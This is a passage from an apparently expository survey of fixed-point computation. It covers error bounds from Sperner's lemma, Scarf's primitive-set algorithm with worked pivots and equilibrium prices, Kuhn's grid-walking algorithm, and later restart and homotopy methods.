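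The first term is below ε″ because y and v lie in the same cell, the second is at most 0 because of the label, and the third is at most the diameter δ. So F raises no coordinate of y by more than ε″ + δ.

The labels do not directly limit how far a coordinate can fall. But the changes in all d + 1 coordinates sum to 0, so a fall in one coordinate is matched by rises in the other d, which add up to at most d(ε″ + δ). Hence

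|F(y) − y| ≤ d(ε″ + δ) ≤ 2dε″ = ε · d/(d + 1) < ε.

Every point of the cell, including each of its vertices, is therefore a weak ε-fixed point.

If F is a map on a triangle with Lipschitz constant L = 3 and the tolerance is ε = 0.06, then ε″ = 0.06/6 = 0.01. F varies by at most 3δ on a cell, so δ should be about 0.01/3, or 1/300. The grid then has 300 steps per side, 90,000 cells and 45,451 vertices.

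This choice is generous. With δ = 1/300, the bound on the residual is 2(0.01 + 1/300), or about 0.027, less than half of what is allowed. If one puts the Lipschitz constant into the argument directly, the bound becomes

|F(y) − y| ≤ d(L + 1)δ,

so any N above d(L + 1)/ε will do. In the example 134 steps a side are enough, which gives 17,956 cells.

The factor d appears because each label identifies a coordinate that does not rise, but not how far that coordinate falls. Kuhn's paper avoids this with a version of Sperner's lemma for a cube. Each grid point gets a string of bits, one per coordinate. The bit is 0 where F does not lower the coordinate and 1 where F does not raise it, with a convention for ties and for the boundary. Kuhn proves that some small simplex, contained in one cube of the grid, has both a 0 and a 1 among its vertices' bits for every coordinate. The argument above then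 limits both rises and falls, and the residual is at most (L + 1)δ in any dimension.

A cube is also much easier to subdivide than a simplex, which is why Kuhn used it. *Theory Brouwer_Fixpoint*, Himmelmann's computer-checked proof of Brouwer's theorem, follows Kuhn's argument because it does not need barycentric subdivision.

### Fully labelled cells without a fixed point

On a segment, a fully labelled cell always contains a fixed point. F either fixes one end of the cell or moves the two ends in opposite directions, in which case its graph crosses the diagonal between them. In a triangle, a fully labelled cell may not contain a fixed point. For example, when F sends every point to the centre and N = 2, the only fixed point is in the middle cell, which has only the labels 0 and 1.

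In that example the fully labelled cell is at least next to the one with the fixed point. It can also be at the other end of the simplex. Consider the map

F(x₀, x₁, x₂) = ((x₀ + x₁ + ηx₂)/2, (x₀ + x₁ + ηx₂)/2, (1 − η)x₂)

with η = 0.001. It takes a thousandth of x₂ away, adds this to x₀ + x₁ and divides the new sum equally between the first two coordinates. It never increases the distance between two points, and its only fixed point is (1/2, 1/2, 0).

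On the grid with 300 steps a side, a vertex gets label 0 if x₀ > x₁ and label 1 if x₁ > x₀. If x₀ = x₁, F raises both and lowers x₂, so the label is 2, except at the fixed point, which gets label 0. The cell with vertices (0, 0, 1), (1/300, 0, 299/300) and (0, 1/300, 299/300) is therefore fully labelled. F moves no point of this cell by more than about 0.0022, well within the tolerance of 0.06, yet every point of the cell is at least 299/300 from the fixed point.

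The grid has 299 fully labelled cells, which form a line from this corner towards (1/2, 1/2, 0), and none of them contains the fixed point. F lowers x₂ at all three vertices of the corner cell, so that cell cannot contain a fixed point. The labels don't show this because each vertex is labelled only with the first coordinate that F lowers.

A finer grid helps, because for this map a vertex labelled 0 can be next to one labelled 1 only where x₂ is below about 1000/N. With N = 100,000, all the fully labelled cells are therefore within about 0.01 of the fixed point. But this value of N depends on η, and the grid has ten billion cells. A far coarser grid would satisfy the error bound, which controls only the residual.

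### Brouwer's theorem from Sperner's lemma

Sperner's lemma also implies that an exact fixed point exists. Border's proof, like Kuhn's for the triangle, uses the labels directly, without the error bound or a Lipschitz constant.

Take a sequence of subdivisions whose cells shrink to diameter 0, and choose a fully labelled cell in each. By the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem, some subsequence of these cells converges to a point z. This is the nonconstructive step that Scarf pointed out. For each i from 0 to d, the vertices labelled i in this subsequence also converge to z. Each such vertex v satisfies F(v)ᵢ ≤ vᵢ, so F(z)ᵢ ≤ zᵢ by continuity. Since the coordinates of F(z) and those of z both sum to 1, none of these inequalities can be strict, so F(z) = z.

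According to Ivanov (2009), in *Sperner's lemma, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, and cohomology*, Sperner was interested in theorems of Brouwer's other than the fixed-point theorem, including the invariance of dimension. That theorem implies that no continuous map with a continuous inverse turns a space of one dimension into a space of another. Many people wrongly believe that Sperner was looking for an elementary proof of the fixed-point theorem, which his paper does not mention. Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz later made the connection with fixed points.

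They did so through a statement about closed sets, which are sets that contain the limits of their convergent sequences. Suppose that closed sets C₀, …, C_d cover the simplex, and that each face lies in the union of the sets with the same indices as its corners. Then some point belongs to all of the sets. To derive Brouwer's theorem, let Cᵢ be the set of points x with F(x)ᵢ ≤ xᵢ, the condition that allows x to carry label i. A point in all of these sets is allowed every label, and it is a fixed point of F.

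## Scarf's algorithm with primitive sets

Sperner's lemma guarantees a fully labelled cell, but its proof only counts cells. Scarf's 1967 algorithm follows a definite path to a fully labelled group of points without cutting the simplex into cells. It needs only a finite list of points, which may be scattered over the simplex. Scarf called the groups along the path primitive sets.

### Games, the core and prices

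Scarf came to fixed points from game theory. According to the 1973 prize citation in INFORMS's *Herbert E. Scarf*, his method combines an idea of Lemke and Howson with a combinatorial counterpart of pivoting in linear programming.

Lemke and Howson's 1964 algorithm finds an equilibrium of a two-player game. It gives every pure strategy of either player a label. A pair of mixed strategies has that label if the pure strategy has probability 0 or is a best reply to the other player's mixed strategy. A pair with all the labels is an equilibrium, since every strategy in use is then a best reply. The algorithm starts from an artificial pair in which neither player uses any strategy, which has all the labels. It drops one label and moves along an edge until it picks up a new one. If this is the label it dropped first, the algorithm stops. Otherwise the new label duplicates one already present, and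 the algorithm drops the older copy and continues.

The second source was Scarf's work on the core of an n-person game, which is the set of outcomes that no coalition of players can improve on for all its members. If we list what each coalition can offer its members, a feasible outcome is in the core when no listed offer gives every member of that coalition more. The definition of a primitive set has the same form, with coordinates in place of players. Ivanov (2022), in *Scarf's theorems, simplices, and oriented matroids*, describes Scarf's proof of Brouwer's theorem as a by-product of his paper on the core.

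That paper circulated in 1965, and Scarf circulated the one on fixed points in November 1966. Scarf also wanted to compute equilibrium prices, and *On the Computation of Equilibrium Prices* (Scarf, 1967) cites both papers.

### Primitive sets

Take a finite list of points in general position inside the unit simplex, which here means that no two points agree in any coordinate. Add the d + 1 sides of the simplex to the list, where side i is the face on which coordinate i is 0.

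Any d + 1 members of the extended list determine a lower limit aᵢ for each coordinate i. If side i is one of these members, aᵢ is 0. Otherwise aᵢ is the smallest value of coordinate i among the points in the set. The points of the simplex with xᵢ ≥ aᵢ for every i form a smaller simplex with faces parallel to those of the large one. The d + 1 members are a primitive set if no listed point lies strictly inside the smaller simplex, meaning that none has xᵢ > aᵢ for every i.

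*Scarf's Theorem and Applications in Combinatorics* (Rioux, 2006) represents each side by an extra point outside the simplex, such as (−1, 1, 1) for side 0 of a triangle. This gives the same primitive sets.

As an example, take these seven points in a triangle:

| Point | Coordinate 0 | Coordinate 1 | Coordinate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
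| D | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| E | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| G | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| H | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.70 |

The points A, B and C have the lower limits 0.50, 0.08 and 0.12. Their small triangle is bounded by the lines through B parallel to side 0, through C parallel to side 1 and through A parallel to side 2. Each side of this triangle contains one of the three points, and no listed point lies inside, so {A, B, C} is a primitive set. The set {A, B, D} is not primitive, because its limits are 0.42, 0.18 and 0.12 and B's coordinates exceed all three. B therefore lies inside the small triangle of this set, while A lies on two of its sides and D on the third.

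Each member of a primitive set determines exactly one lower limit. This is because there are as many members as limits, and a chosen point that determined none would lie inside the small simplex, where no chosen point is allowed.

### The replacement lemma

If we remove one member from a primitive set, exactly one other point or side can replace it to form another primitive set. The only exception is when the set consists of d sides and one listed point, and we remove that point.

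The proof also gives a method for finding the substitute. Suppose we remove A from {A, B, C}. A lies on the side of the small triangle that limits x₂, so we move that side inwards until it meets the next member, which is B at x₂ = 0.14 (C is at 0.40). B now lies on two sides, so we can move the side it was on before, x₀ = 0.50, outwards. We lower x₀ until this side meets a listed point with x₁ > 0.08 and x₂ > 0.14. The first such point is D, at x₀ = 0.42, so D is the substitute. If there were no such point, the side would reach side 0 of the large triangle, and side 0 would be the substitute.

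To see that no other substitute works, consider which limit the newcomer accounts for:

- If it took over coordinate 1 from C, C would have to account for coordinate 2. But B has a smaller coordinate 2 than C.
- If it took A's old place in coordinate 2, the other two limits would stay the same. Either the newcomer would lie inside the old triangle or A would lie inside the new one.
- It must therefore account for coordinate 0. If it were not the first point that the moving side meets, the first one would lie inside the new triangle.

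The same argument works in every dimension. In the exceptional case, the single listed point is the one with the largest value of some coordinate, say coordinate 0. Replacing it with any other listed point would leave the original point inside the new small simplex. Replacing it with the missing side 0 would give the set of all sides, which is not primitive because every listed point lies inside the large simplex.

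Ivanov shows that the lemma holds for any finite set with d + 1 orderings, one for each coordinate, because the proof only compares two points in one coordinate at a time.

### Labels and the path

Scarf's labels reverse the inequality of the previous section. A listed point x gets the smallest label i for which F(x)ᵢ ≥ xᵢ, so the map does not lower coordinate i. Such an i exists because the coordinates of x and F(x) have the same sum. Side i gets label i.

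The reversal is necessary because a side can take the place of a point. On side i, coordinate i is 0 and F cannot lower it, so the new inequality always holds there, while the old one, F(x)ᵢ ≤ xᵢ, may fail. For example, let F send every point of a segment to the segment's midpoint. Under the old rule, a listed point very close to side 0 has label 1. That point and side 0 would together count as fully labelled, although F moves the point by almost 1/2.

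The algorithm looks for a primitive set with all the labels from 0 to d:

1. Start with sides 1 to d and the listed point that has the largest coordinate 0. No listed point lies inside their small simplex, so this is a primitive set.
2. Find the label of the newest member, evaluating F if it is a listed point.
3. If the label is 0, stop.
4. Otherwise, an older member has the same label. Remove it, bring in its unique substitute and return to step 2.

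Until the algorithm stops, every set on the path has the labels 1 to d, with one of them appearing twice. Only the two members with the repeated label can be removed without losing a label. Removing one leads to the next set on the path, and removing the other leads back to the previous set. The starting set has only the forward move, because removing its single listed point is the exceptional case of the lemma.

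The path therefore cannot cycle. If it did, it would return to the first repeated set from one of that set's neighbours. But it had already visited every such neighbour on its first passage, so it would have repeated a neighbour even earlier, which is a contradiction. Since there are finitely many primitive sets, the path must end, and it can end only when label 0 appears. The path cannot reach the set of all sides, because that set's only neighbour on such a path is the starting set, to which the path does not return.

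Rioux adds that any other fully labelled primitive sets come in pairs, joined by paths of the same kind, so the total number of fully labelled primitive sets is odd. In *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean*, Lyu and Li (2026) checked this theorem by computer, along with derivations of Brouwer's theorem and of the existence of Nash equilibria. Their proof takes 4,768 lines.

### Four pivots on seven points

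Let F send every point of the triangle to the centre (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). A listed point's label is then its first coordinate that is at most 1/3. On the list above, the algorithm takes the following path:

| Primitive set | Lower limits | Newest member's label | Next to leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| side 1, side 2, A | 0.70, 0, 0 | A has 1 | side 1 |
| side 2, A, B | 0.50, 0.18, 0 | B has 2 | side 2 |
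| A, B, C | 0.50, 0.08, 0.12 | C has 1 | A |
| B, C, D | 0.42, 0.08, 0.14 | D has 1 | C |
| B, D, E | 0.30, 0.24, 0.14 | E has 0 | none |

In the first pivot, side 1 leaves, and A takes over the limit on coordinate 1. The entering point must have x₁ > 0.18 and, subject to that, the largest possible x₀. C has a larger x₀ than B, but its x₁ is only 0.08, so B enters. C enters at the second pivot, when the limit on coordinate 1 is free again. The third pivot replaces A with D, as described above.

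After the fourth pivot, B, D and E have the labels 2, 1 and 0, and the algorithm stops, having evaluated F at five of the seven points. The final triangle contains the centre, but it is large. F moves one of its corners by about 0.29, but moves E by less than 0.05.

### What the output guarantees

In a fully labelled primitive set, the small simplex contains, for every i, a point at which F does not lower coordinate i. This point is either the member with label i or, if side i is a member, any point of the small simplex on that side. The error bound of the previous section then applies with rises and falls exchanged. If s is the diameter of the small simplex, every point y in it satisfies

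|F(y) − y| ≤ d(L + 1)s,

where L is a Lipschitz constant of F.

A dense list of points makes the small simplex small. This simplex is a copy of the large one, scaled by the factor s = 1 − (a₀ + … + a_d), and each coordinate of its centre is s/(d + 1) above the lower limit. Suppose every point of the large simplex is within η of some listed point. If s/(d + 1) were greater than η, a listed point near the centre would lie inside the small simplex, which is impossible for a primitive set. Hence s is at most (d + 1)η. Ivanov gives this argument for Euclidean distance. To obtain a weak ε-fixed point, it is enough to have η below ε/(d(d + 1)(L + 1)). With d = 2, L = 3 and ε = 0.06, this bound is 0.0025.

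Scarf claimed an approximate fixed point only in this weak sense. Later descriptions are sometimes less careful. Jansen and Louter, in *An Efficient Way of Programming Eaves' Fixed Point Algorithm* (1977), write that the labels bring the algorithm to the neighbourhood of a fixed point. As with the cells of a subdivision, this is true on a segment but can fail in a triangle. Consider the map

F(x) = (0.999(x₀ + x₁)/2, 0.999(x₀ + x₁)/2, x₂ + 0.001(x₀ + x₁)).

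The only fixed point of F is (0, 0, 1). A listed point can get label 2 only if x₀ and x₁ differ by less than 0.001. If the list contains no such point, label 2 can come only from side 2, and every fully labelled primitive set consists of side 2, a point with x₀ < x₁ and a point with x₀ > x₁. If the list is also dense, all such sets are close to (1/2, 1/2, 0). The algorithm therefore stops almost as far from the fixed point as the triangle allows, even though F hardly moves the points it finds.

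### Vector labels

An ordinary label records one coordinate that F does not lower, but not how far F moves the point. Scarf's more general version labels each listed point with a vector of d + 1 entries. Side i gets the unit vector eᵢ, which has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Ivanov explains that Scarf needed vector labels for his work on games.

With vector labels, the algorithm takes a vector b with positive entries and looks for a primitive set whose label vectors have a non-negative combination equal to b. This requirement, that a system of linear equations has a non-negative solution, replaces the requirement that all labels are different. If every label is a unit vector, a solution exists only when all d + 1 unit vectors occur, so ordinary labels are a special case.

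During the run the algorithm keeps a primitive set and a basis, which is a group of d + 1 label vectors with non-negative weights that give b. The two correspond in all but one member. At the start, the primitive set is sides 1 to d and one listed point, and the basis is e₀, …, e_d. Two kinds of step then alternate:

- The newest point's vector enters the basis. Its weight grows from 0 while the other weights adjust to keep the sum equal to b, until one of them falls to 0. That vector leaves. This is a pivot of the simplex method in linear programming.
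- If the vector that leaves is e₀, the set and the basis now match, and the algorithm stops. Otherwise the corresponding member leaves the primitive set, and the replacement lemma supplies a new one.

Apart from ties, both steps are unique and reversible, so the path cannot cycle, for the same reason as before.

Jansen and Louter report that, to find fixed points, Scarf labelled each point x with the vector F(x) − x + (1, …, 1) and took b = (1, …, 1). Scarf considered vector labels generally more efficient than ordinary ones. Earlier researchers knew how to imitate vector labels with ordinary ones only by enormously increasing the dimension, but van Maaren found that a modified form of primitive sets makes this increase unnecessary. Vector labels also lead directly to Kakutani's theorem, which extends Brouwer's to maps that assign a convex set of points to each point. In economics, such maps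 arise when a buyer is indifferent between several purchases.

### Market prices

Traders bring fixed stocks of d + 1 goods to a market and exchange them. Let p be a price vector in the unit simplex, q(p) the vector of total demands at these prices, and w the vector of total stocks. The excess demand for good i is zᵢ(p) = qᵢ(p) − wᵢ. In equilibrium, excess demand is 0 for every good with a positive price and at most 0 for the others.

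If all traders spend exactly what their own stocks are worth, then total spending equals the total value of the stocks at any prices, in equilibrium or not:

p₀z₀(p) + p₁z₁(p) + … + p_d z_d(p) = 0.

This is Walras' law.

With vector labels, one can use demand directly instead of first turning excess demand into a map of the price simplex, as ordinary labels require. Let the label of a listed price vector p be q(p), and let b be w. The unit vector eᵢ of a side then represents a unit of good i that nobody buys.

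Suppose that the algorithm has stopped and the list is dense. The listed prices in the final set are then all close to one price vector p. If demand is continuous there, their demand vectors are all close to q(p). Let Y be the sum of their weights. The equations say that, approximately,

Y · q(p) + unsold goods = w,

and good i can be left unsold only if side i is in the set, in which case pᵢ is close to 0. Now multiply the equation for each good by its price and add them up. The unsold goods contribute almost nothing, so Y times the value of demand is approximately the value of the stocks. By Walras' law these two values are equal, so Y is approximately 1. Demand therefore nearly equals supply for every good, except that goods with a price near 0 may be in surplus.

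Two goods are enough to show the steps. One trader owns a unit of good 0 and wants only good 1. The other owns a unit of good 1 and spends half their income on each good. Total demand is p₁/(2p₀) for good 0 and 1/2 + p₀/p₁ for good 1, so the equilibrium price of good 0 is 1/3. Let the list contain the prices 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for good 0.

The run starts with side 1 and the price 0.9. The demand vector at 0.9 enters the basis and forces out e₁, so side 1 leaves the primitive set and 0.7 replaces it. In the next two rounds 0.7 forces out 0.9, and 0.5 forces out 0.7. The basis then consists of e₀ and the demand vector at 0.5, (0.5, 1.5), each with weight 2/3. Good 1 is used up, and two thirds of a unit of good 0 is unsold. Then 0.3 enters, and its demand vector forces out e₀. The final primitive set is {0.5, 0.3}, with weights of about 0.185 and 0.778.

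The midpoint of these two prices is 0.4. Averaging them with the weights, which ordinary labels do not provide, gives 0.338, much closer to the equilibrium price of 1/3.

### Grids and published computations

On an irregular list, each pivot requires a search for the next point. On a regular grid a formula replaces the search. Points of a grid often agree in a coordinate, so one breaks ties by comparing further coordinates in a fixed order. The primitive sets are then the cells of a regular subdivision, and Jansen and Louter give the replacement rule. Arrange the points of the set in lexicographic order, and replace a point by the sum of its two neighbours in this order minus the point itself, treating the first and last points as neighbours. For example, on a grid with ten steps a side, the set (3, 5, 2), (3, 6, 1), (4, 5, 1), in tenths, loses its middle point and gains

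(3, 5, 2) + (4, 5, 1) − (3, 6, 1) = (4, 4, 2).

The program has to store only the members of the current primitive set and, with vector labels, the current basis. With ten goods and 100 steps a side, the set has ten members, while the full grid has about 4.3 trillion points.

The path can still be long. Jansen and Louter point out that it usually starts near a corner, possibly far from where it ends, and that the chosen grid limits the accuracy. Using a finer grid means starting again at the corner, so users had to improve the final answer with another numerical method. Eaves's algorithm avoids the restart by joining grids with 1, 2, 4, 8, … steps a side into one structure, where a single path leads from coarse grids to finer ones. *A Refinement Procedure for Computing Fixed Points Using Scarf's Primitive Sets* later presented a refinement method for primitive sets themselves.

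Scarf and Terje Hansen applied the algorithm to economic problems after 1967. Hansen used a fixed-point algorithm for optimization in *A Fixed Point Algorithm for Approximating the Optimal Solution of a Concave Programming Problem* (1969). Their joint work led to the book *The Computation of Economic Equilibria* (1973). According to INFORMS, the book contains worked examples and describes how the algorithms performed in computing equilibrium prices, optimal solutions of convex programs and outcomes in the core.

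## Kuhn's algorithm with a regular subdivision

In 1968 Harold Kuhn replaced the primitive sets of Scarf's algorithm with the cells of a regular subdivision, in which a short formula gives the next point. His algorithm moves from cell to cell through the doors of Sperner's lemma and stores only one cell at a time.

Talman recounts in *Variable Dimension Fixed Point Algorithms and Triangulations* (1980) that Terje Hansen found an efficient replacement rule for Scarf's primitive sets in 1968. Kuhn pointed out that the rule describes the step between neighbouring cells of a subdivision that Freudenthal had published in 1942. According to Ivanov's *Beyond Sperner's lemma* (2017), Kuhn also interpreted primitive sets in general as a simplicial complex, a collection of simplices that fit together along shared faces. Hurewicz had already used arguments based on walking along a path of simplices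 in 1929. Later papers do not always distinguish Scarf's algorithm from Kuhn's. For example, Etessami and Yannakakis describe Scarf's as a walk through small simplices.

### One vertex and a permutation

We divide each side of the unit simplex into N equal parts and measure coordinates in units of 1/N. A grid point is a list of d + 1 whole numbers that sum to N. For j = 1, …, d, let u_j be the step that moves one unit from coordinate j − 1 to coordinate j. In a triangle, u₁ = (−1, 1, 0) and u₂ = (0, −1, 1).

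A grid point X₀ and a permutation π = (π₁, …, π_d) of the numbers 1 to d describe a cell. Its other vertices come from taking each step once, in the order π:

X₁ = X₀ + u_π₁, X₂ = X₁ + u_π₂, and so on up to X_d.

In a triangle, the orders (1, 2) and (2, 1) give cells that point in opposite directions. Only two steps change any given coordinate, one up and one down, so any two vertices of a cell differ by at most one unit in each coordinate.

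The cells come from a subdivision of the cube that Kuhn used in 1960. Let y_j be the sum of the coordinates x_j, x_{j+1}, …, x_d. The step u_j raises y_j by one unit and leaves the other sums unchanged. In the coordinates y_j, the vertices of a cell lie along a path that follows the edges of a small cube from one corner to the opposite one, and π is the order in which the path uses the directions. There are d! such paths, and each gives one cell, so the small cube is divided into d! cells. For the cell that contains a given point, rounding the point's sums y_j down gives X₀, and sorting the indices by the fractional parts of the sums, largest first, gives π.

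### The replacement formula

Let u₀ = −(u₁ + … + u_d). This step leads from X_d back to X₀, so the steps now form a closed loop through all the vertices of the cell. Suppose that the vertex w has to leave. If u_j is the step into w and u_i is the step out of it, the new vertex is

w′ = w + u_i − u_j.

The formula reverses the order of the two steps, so the loop still passes through all the other vertices. The old and new cells share the face opposite w, and no other cell contains it.

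Updating π is equally simple:

- If w is neither X₀ nor X_d, two neighbouring entries of π change places.
- If X₀ leaves, X₁ becomes the first vertex and the first entry of π moves to the end.
- If X_d leaves, w′ becomes the first vertex and the last entry of π moves to the front.

For example, take the cell in a tetrahedron with N = 4, X₀ = (2, 1, 1, 0) and π = (2, 1, 3). Its other vertices are (2, 0, 2, 0), (1, 1, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1). If (2, 0, 2, 0) leaves, the step in was u₂ and the step out was u₁, so the new vertex is

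(2, 0, 2, 0) + (−1, 1, 0, 0) − (0, −1, 1, 0) = (1, 2, 1, 0),

and π becomes (1, 2, 3). Since w − u_j and w + u_i are the neighbours of w in the loop, this is the same rule as Jansen and Louter's for primitive sets on a grid.

### An extra layer with one door

As in the proof of Sperner's lemma, a door is a face with the labels 0 to d − 1. The side where coordinate d is 0 may have three or more outer doors, so a path that enters through one may leave through another without reaching a fully labelled cell.

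*Simplicial Fixed Point Algorithms* (van der Laan, 1980) describes how Kuhn dealt with this. Kuhn extended the grid by one layer beyond that side, to points whose coordinate d is −1. F is not defined there, so each of these points gets an artificial label, the number of its largest coordinate, or the smallest such number if there is a tie. If N = pd for some integer p, the outer layer contains exactly one door. Its vertices are the d points at which one of the coordinates 0 to d − 1 equals p + 1 and the rest equal p.

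There is no other door. Coordinates 0 to d − 1 of a point in the layer sum to pd + 1, so the largest of them is at least p + 1. A door has a vertex with each label i below d, and coordinate i of that vertex is at least p + 1. Coordinates vary by at most one unit within a cell, so coordinate i is at least p at every vertex of the door. Since this holds for every i below d and these coordinates sum to pd + 1, each vertex has one of them equal to p + 1 and the others equal to p. Only d points fit this description, so they must be the door's d vertices.

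The extended simplex has no other outer doors, because a point whose coordinate i is 0 never has the label i, whether its label is artificial or comes from F. The starting cell is the one that has the single outer door as a face. Its remaining vertex is (p, …, p, 0), the centre of the side that the layer covers.

### Why the walk must succeed

The algorithm uses Scarf's pivoting rule, except that it stops when it reaches a vertex labelled d rather than 0. Until then, at each step it drops the older of the two vertices that share a label and leaves the cell through its other door.

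The walk never returns to a cell, for the same reason that Scarf's path cannot cycle. Each cell has at most two doors, and the walk never turns back through the door it has just used. To revisit a cell, the walk would have to come from a neighbour it had already revisited, so no cell can be the first to be revisited.

The walk ends because there are finitely many cells. It ends in a cell with one door, because in a cell with two doors the unused door would lead to another cell. The only door to the outside belongs to the starting cell, and the walk does not return there. A cell with one door is fully labelled. This cell lies inside the original simplex, since neither the artificial points nor the points whose coordinate d is 0 have the label d.

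The argument bounds the number of pivots only by the number of cells. It also gives another proof of Sperner's lemma, one that includes a procedure for finding a fully labelled cell.

### Eight pivots on a triangle

Let F(x) = x/2 + c/2 with c = (0.20, 0.35, 0.45). This map moves every point halfway towards c, its only fixed point. Take N = 4, so p = 2, and measure coordinates in quarters, so that c becomes (0.8, 1.4, 1.8) and grid points have integer coordinates. F lowers a coordinate exactly when it exceeds the corresponding coordinate of c. Under the usual rule, a grid point therefore has label 0 if its first coordinate is at least 1, label 1 if its first coordinate is 0 and its second is at least 2, and label 2 otherwise.

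The outer door has the vertices (3, 2, −1) and (2, 3, −1), with the artificial labels 0 and 1. The third vertex of the starting cell is (2, 2, 0). In quarters, the run is as follows:

| X₀ | π | Newest vertex | Its label | Next to leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, −1) | (1, 2) | (2, 2, 0) | 0 | (3, 2, −1) |
| (2, 3, −1) | (2, 1) | (1, 3, 0) | 0 | (2, 2, 0) |
| (2, 3, −1) | (1, 2) | (1, 4, −1) | 1 | (2, 3, −1) |
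| (1, 4, −1) | (2, 1) | (0, 4, 0) | 1 | (1, 4, −1) |
| (1, 3, 0) | (1, 2) | (0, 3, 1) | 1 | (0, 4, 0) |
| (1, 3, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | 0 | (1, 3, 0) |
| (1, 2, 1) | (1, 2) | (0, 2, 2) | 1 | (0, 3, 1) |
| (1, 2, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1, 2) | 0 | (1, 2, 1) |
| (1, 1, 2) | (1, 2) | (0, 1, 3) | 2 | none |

The first four cells lie in the extra layer, where the walk moves along the side of the original triangle until it reaches a door between (1, 3, 0) and (0, 4, 0). It then follows the border between the labels 0 and 1 until the label 2 appears. Altogether it evaluates F at 8 of the 15 grid points.

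The final cell has vertices (1, 1, 2), (0, 2, 2) and (0, 1, 3), labelled 0, 1 and 2. Its centre is (1/12, 1/3, 7/12). F changes the centre's coordinates by about 0.058, 0.008 and −0.067, so the residual there is about 0.067. With d = 2, L = 1/2 and δ = 1/4, the error bound for labelled cells, d(L + 1)δ, guarantees only that the residual is at most 0.75.

The final cell does not contain the fixed point c, because the third coordinate is at least 0.5 throughout the cell and that of c is 0.45. The walk had just left the cell that contains c. Measured in quarters, the sums for c are y₁ = 3.2 and y₂ = 1.8, which give X₀ = (1, 2, 1) and π = (2, 1), the cell in the second-to-last row. Its labels are 0, 1 and 0, so the algorithm did not stop there.

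Van der Laan's own labelling rule labels a point with the coordinate that F lowers most, instead of the first one that F lowers. With this rule, the walk from the same start reaches the same final cell after 6 pivots and 7 evaluations.

### Starting from a corner

In 1969 Kuhn published a second algorithm, which needs no artificial points. It starts at the corner where coordinate 0 equals 1, which has the label 0, and moves along the edge towards the next corner until it reaches a point labelled 1. The last two points it visited form a door into a triangular face of the simplex, and the walk continues through the triangles of that face until it reaches a point labelled 2. It goes up another dimension each time it finds the next label. If the walk comes back to the lower-dimensional face through another door, it goes down a dimension and continues there.

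In the example, this walk visits (4, 0, 0), (3, 1, 0), (2, 2, 0), (1, 3, 0) and (0, 4, 0) along the edge. It enters the triangle through the same door as before and finishes the same way, after 10 evaluations. Van der Laan shows that Kuhn's two algorithms are the extreme cases of one family. The other algorithms in the family start on a face of intermediate dimension.

### A finer grid means starting again

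Like Scarf's algorithm, both of Kuhn's algorithms must restart at the boundary when the user needs a finer grid. For the map above, Kuhn's first algorithm takes 8 pivots for N = 4, 14 for N = 8 and about 150 for N = 100. The grid for N = 100 has 10,000 cells, far more than the number of pivots, but the number of pivots grows in proportion to N, and almost all of them are in regions that a coarse grid has already ruled out.

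Guessing N in advance risks a poor answer if N is too small and a long walk if it is too large. Methods from the 1970s avoid the choice by starting with a coarse grid and refining it.

### The sandwich method

Orin Merrill found the first restart method in 1971. Kuhn and James MacKinnon discovered it independently and published it in 1975 as the sandwich method. It applies Kuhn's extra layer one dimension higher.

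The algorithm places one copy of the simplex above another and fills the space between them with cells of dimension d + 1. The points of the upper copy get their labels from F. The user chooses a starting point v, and each point of the lower copy gets as its label the number of the coordinate in which it exceeds v most. These artificial labels are essentially those of the map that sends every point to v.

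A door is now a face with all the labels from 0 to d. The lower copy contains exactly one door, next to v. The side walls contain none, because the label i is missing wherever coordinate i is 0. A walk that enters through the lower door cannot cycle, for the same reason as before, so it must reach a door in the upper copy, which is a fully labelled cell for F.

Since v can be any grid point, the user can take the answer from one grid as the starting point on the next. The new grid may be finer by any factor, and van der Laan notes that the factor can grow from one run to the next. But the walk must cross an extra dimension, and the artificial points provide no information about F. Each restart also begins from a constant map, which discards any information about the slopes of F from the previous run. Michael Todd improved this by using approximate derivatives.

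### Eaves's homotopy

Curtis Eaves's 1972 method needs no restarts. It uses a homotopy, a continuous deformation of one map into another, and follows a path of approximate fixed points as the map and the grid change.

The simplest version in van der Laan's account uses Kuhn's cells unchanged. A list of d + 1 non-negative whole numbers with sum m represents the point found by dividing each number by m. The lists with sum m make up level m, which is the grid with m steps per side, so level 1 consists of the corners of the simplex. Together the levels form an infinite cone, which Kuhn's cells of dimension d + 1 fill. Level 1 has only one cell, the whole simplex, which is fully labelled because corner i always has label i. The walk enters the cone through this cell and can never leave the cone.

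On a segment one can follow the walk by hand. Suppose that F sends every point to (0.3, 0.7), so that a point has label 0 if its first coordinate exceeds 0.3 and label 1 otherwise. The walk starts with (1, 0), (0, 1) and the midpoint (1, 1), which has label 0. So (1, 0) leaves, and

(0, 1) + (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 2)

enters. It has label 1, so the walk has found a fully labelled cell on level 2, between the first coordinates 0 and 1/2. On the next levels it finds the cells between 0 and 1/3, 1/4 and 1/2, 1/5 and 2/5, and 1/6 and 1/3. Each of them contains 0.3.

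This walk needs two new points per level, so it would need almost 2,000 points to reach a grid with 1,000 steps. Eaves therefore used grids whose number of steps doubles with each refinement, reaching 1,024 after ten. He and Romesh Saigal extended the method to maps on unbounded space.

The path can also return from a fine grid to a coarser one, which Van der Laan counts as an advantage when an earlier level has produced a point that is nearly fixed but not close to a fixed point. This can happen with the map with η = 0.001 in the section "Labelled subdivisions and Sperner's lemma", whose fully labelled cells reach a far corner on a coarse grid but not on a fine one. A path that has gone to the wrong corner has to cross the triangle again. The homotopy can do part of this on coarse levels, where each step is long, while a method that restarts on the fine grid has to cross entirely in small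 steps.

However, the homotopy works with cells of dimension d + 1, and Eaves's form of it can refine the grid by at most a factor of two at a time. Around 1980, van der Laan and Talman, and independently Shamir, found versions that allow any factor.

### Restarting without an extra dimension

Gerard van der Laan and Dolf Talman published a restart method in 1979 that needs neither an extra dimension nor artificial points. Two earlier attempts had not solved the problem. Talman cites Todd's assessment that Tuy's method takes a lot of computing time and that Garcia and Gould's method may fail to find an answer.

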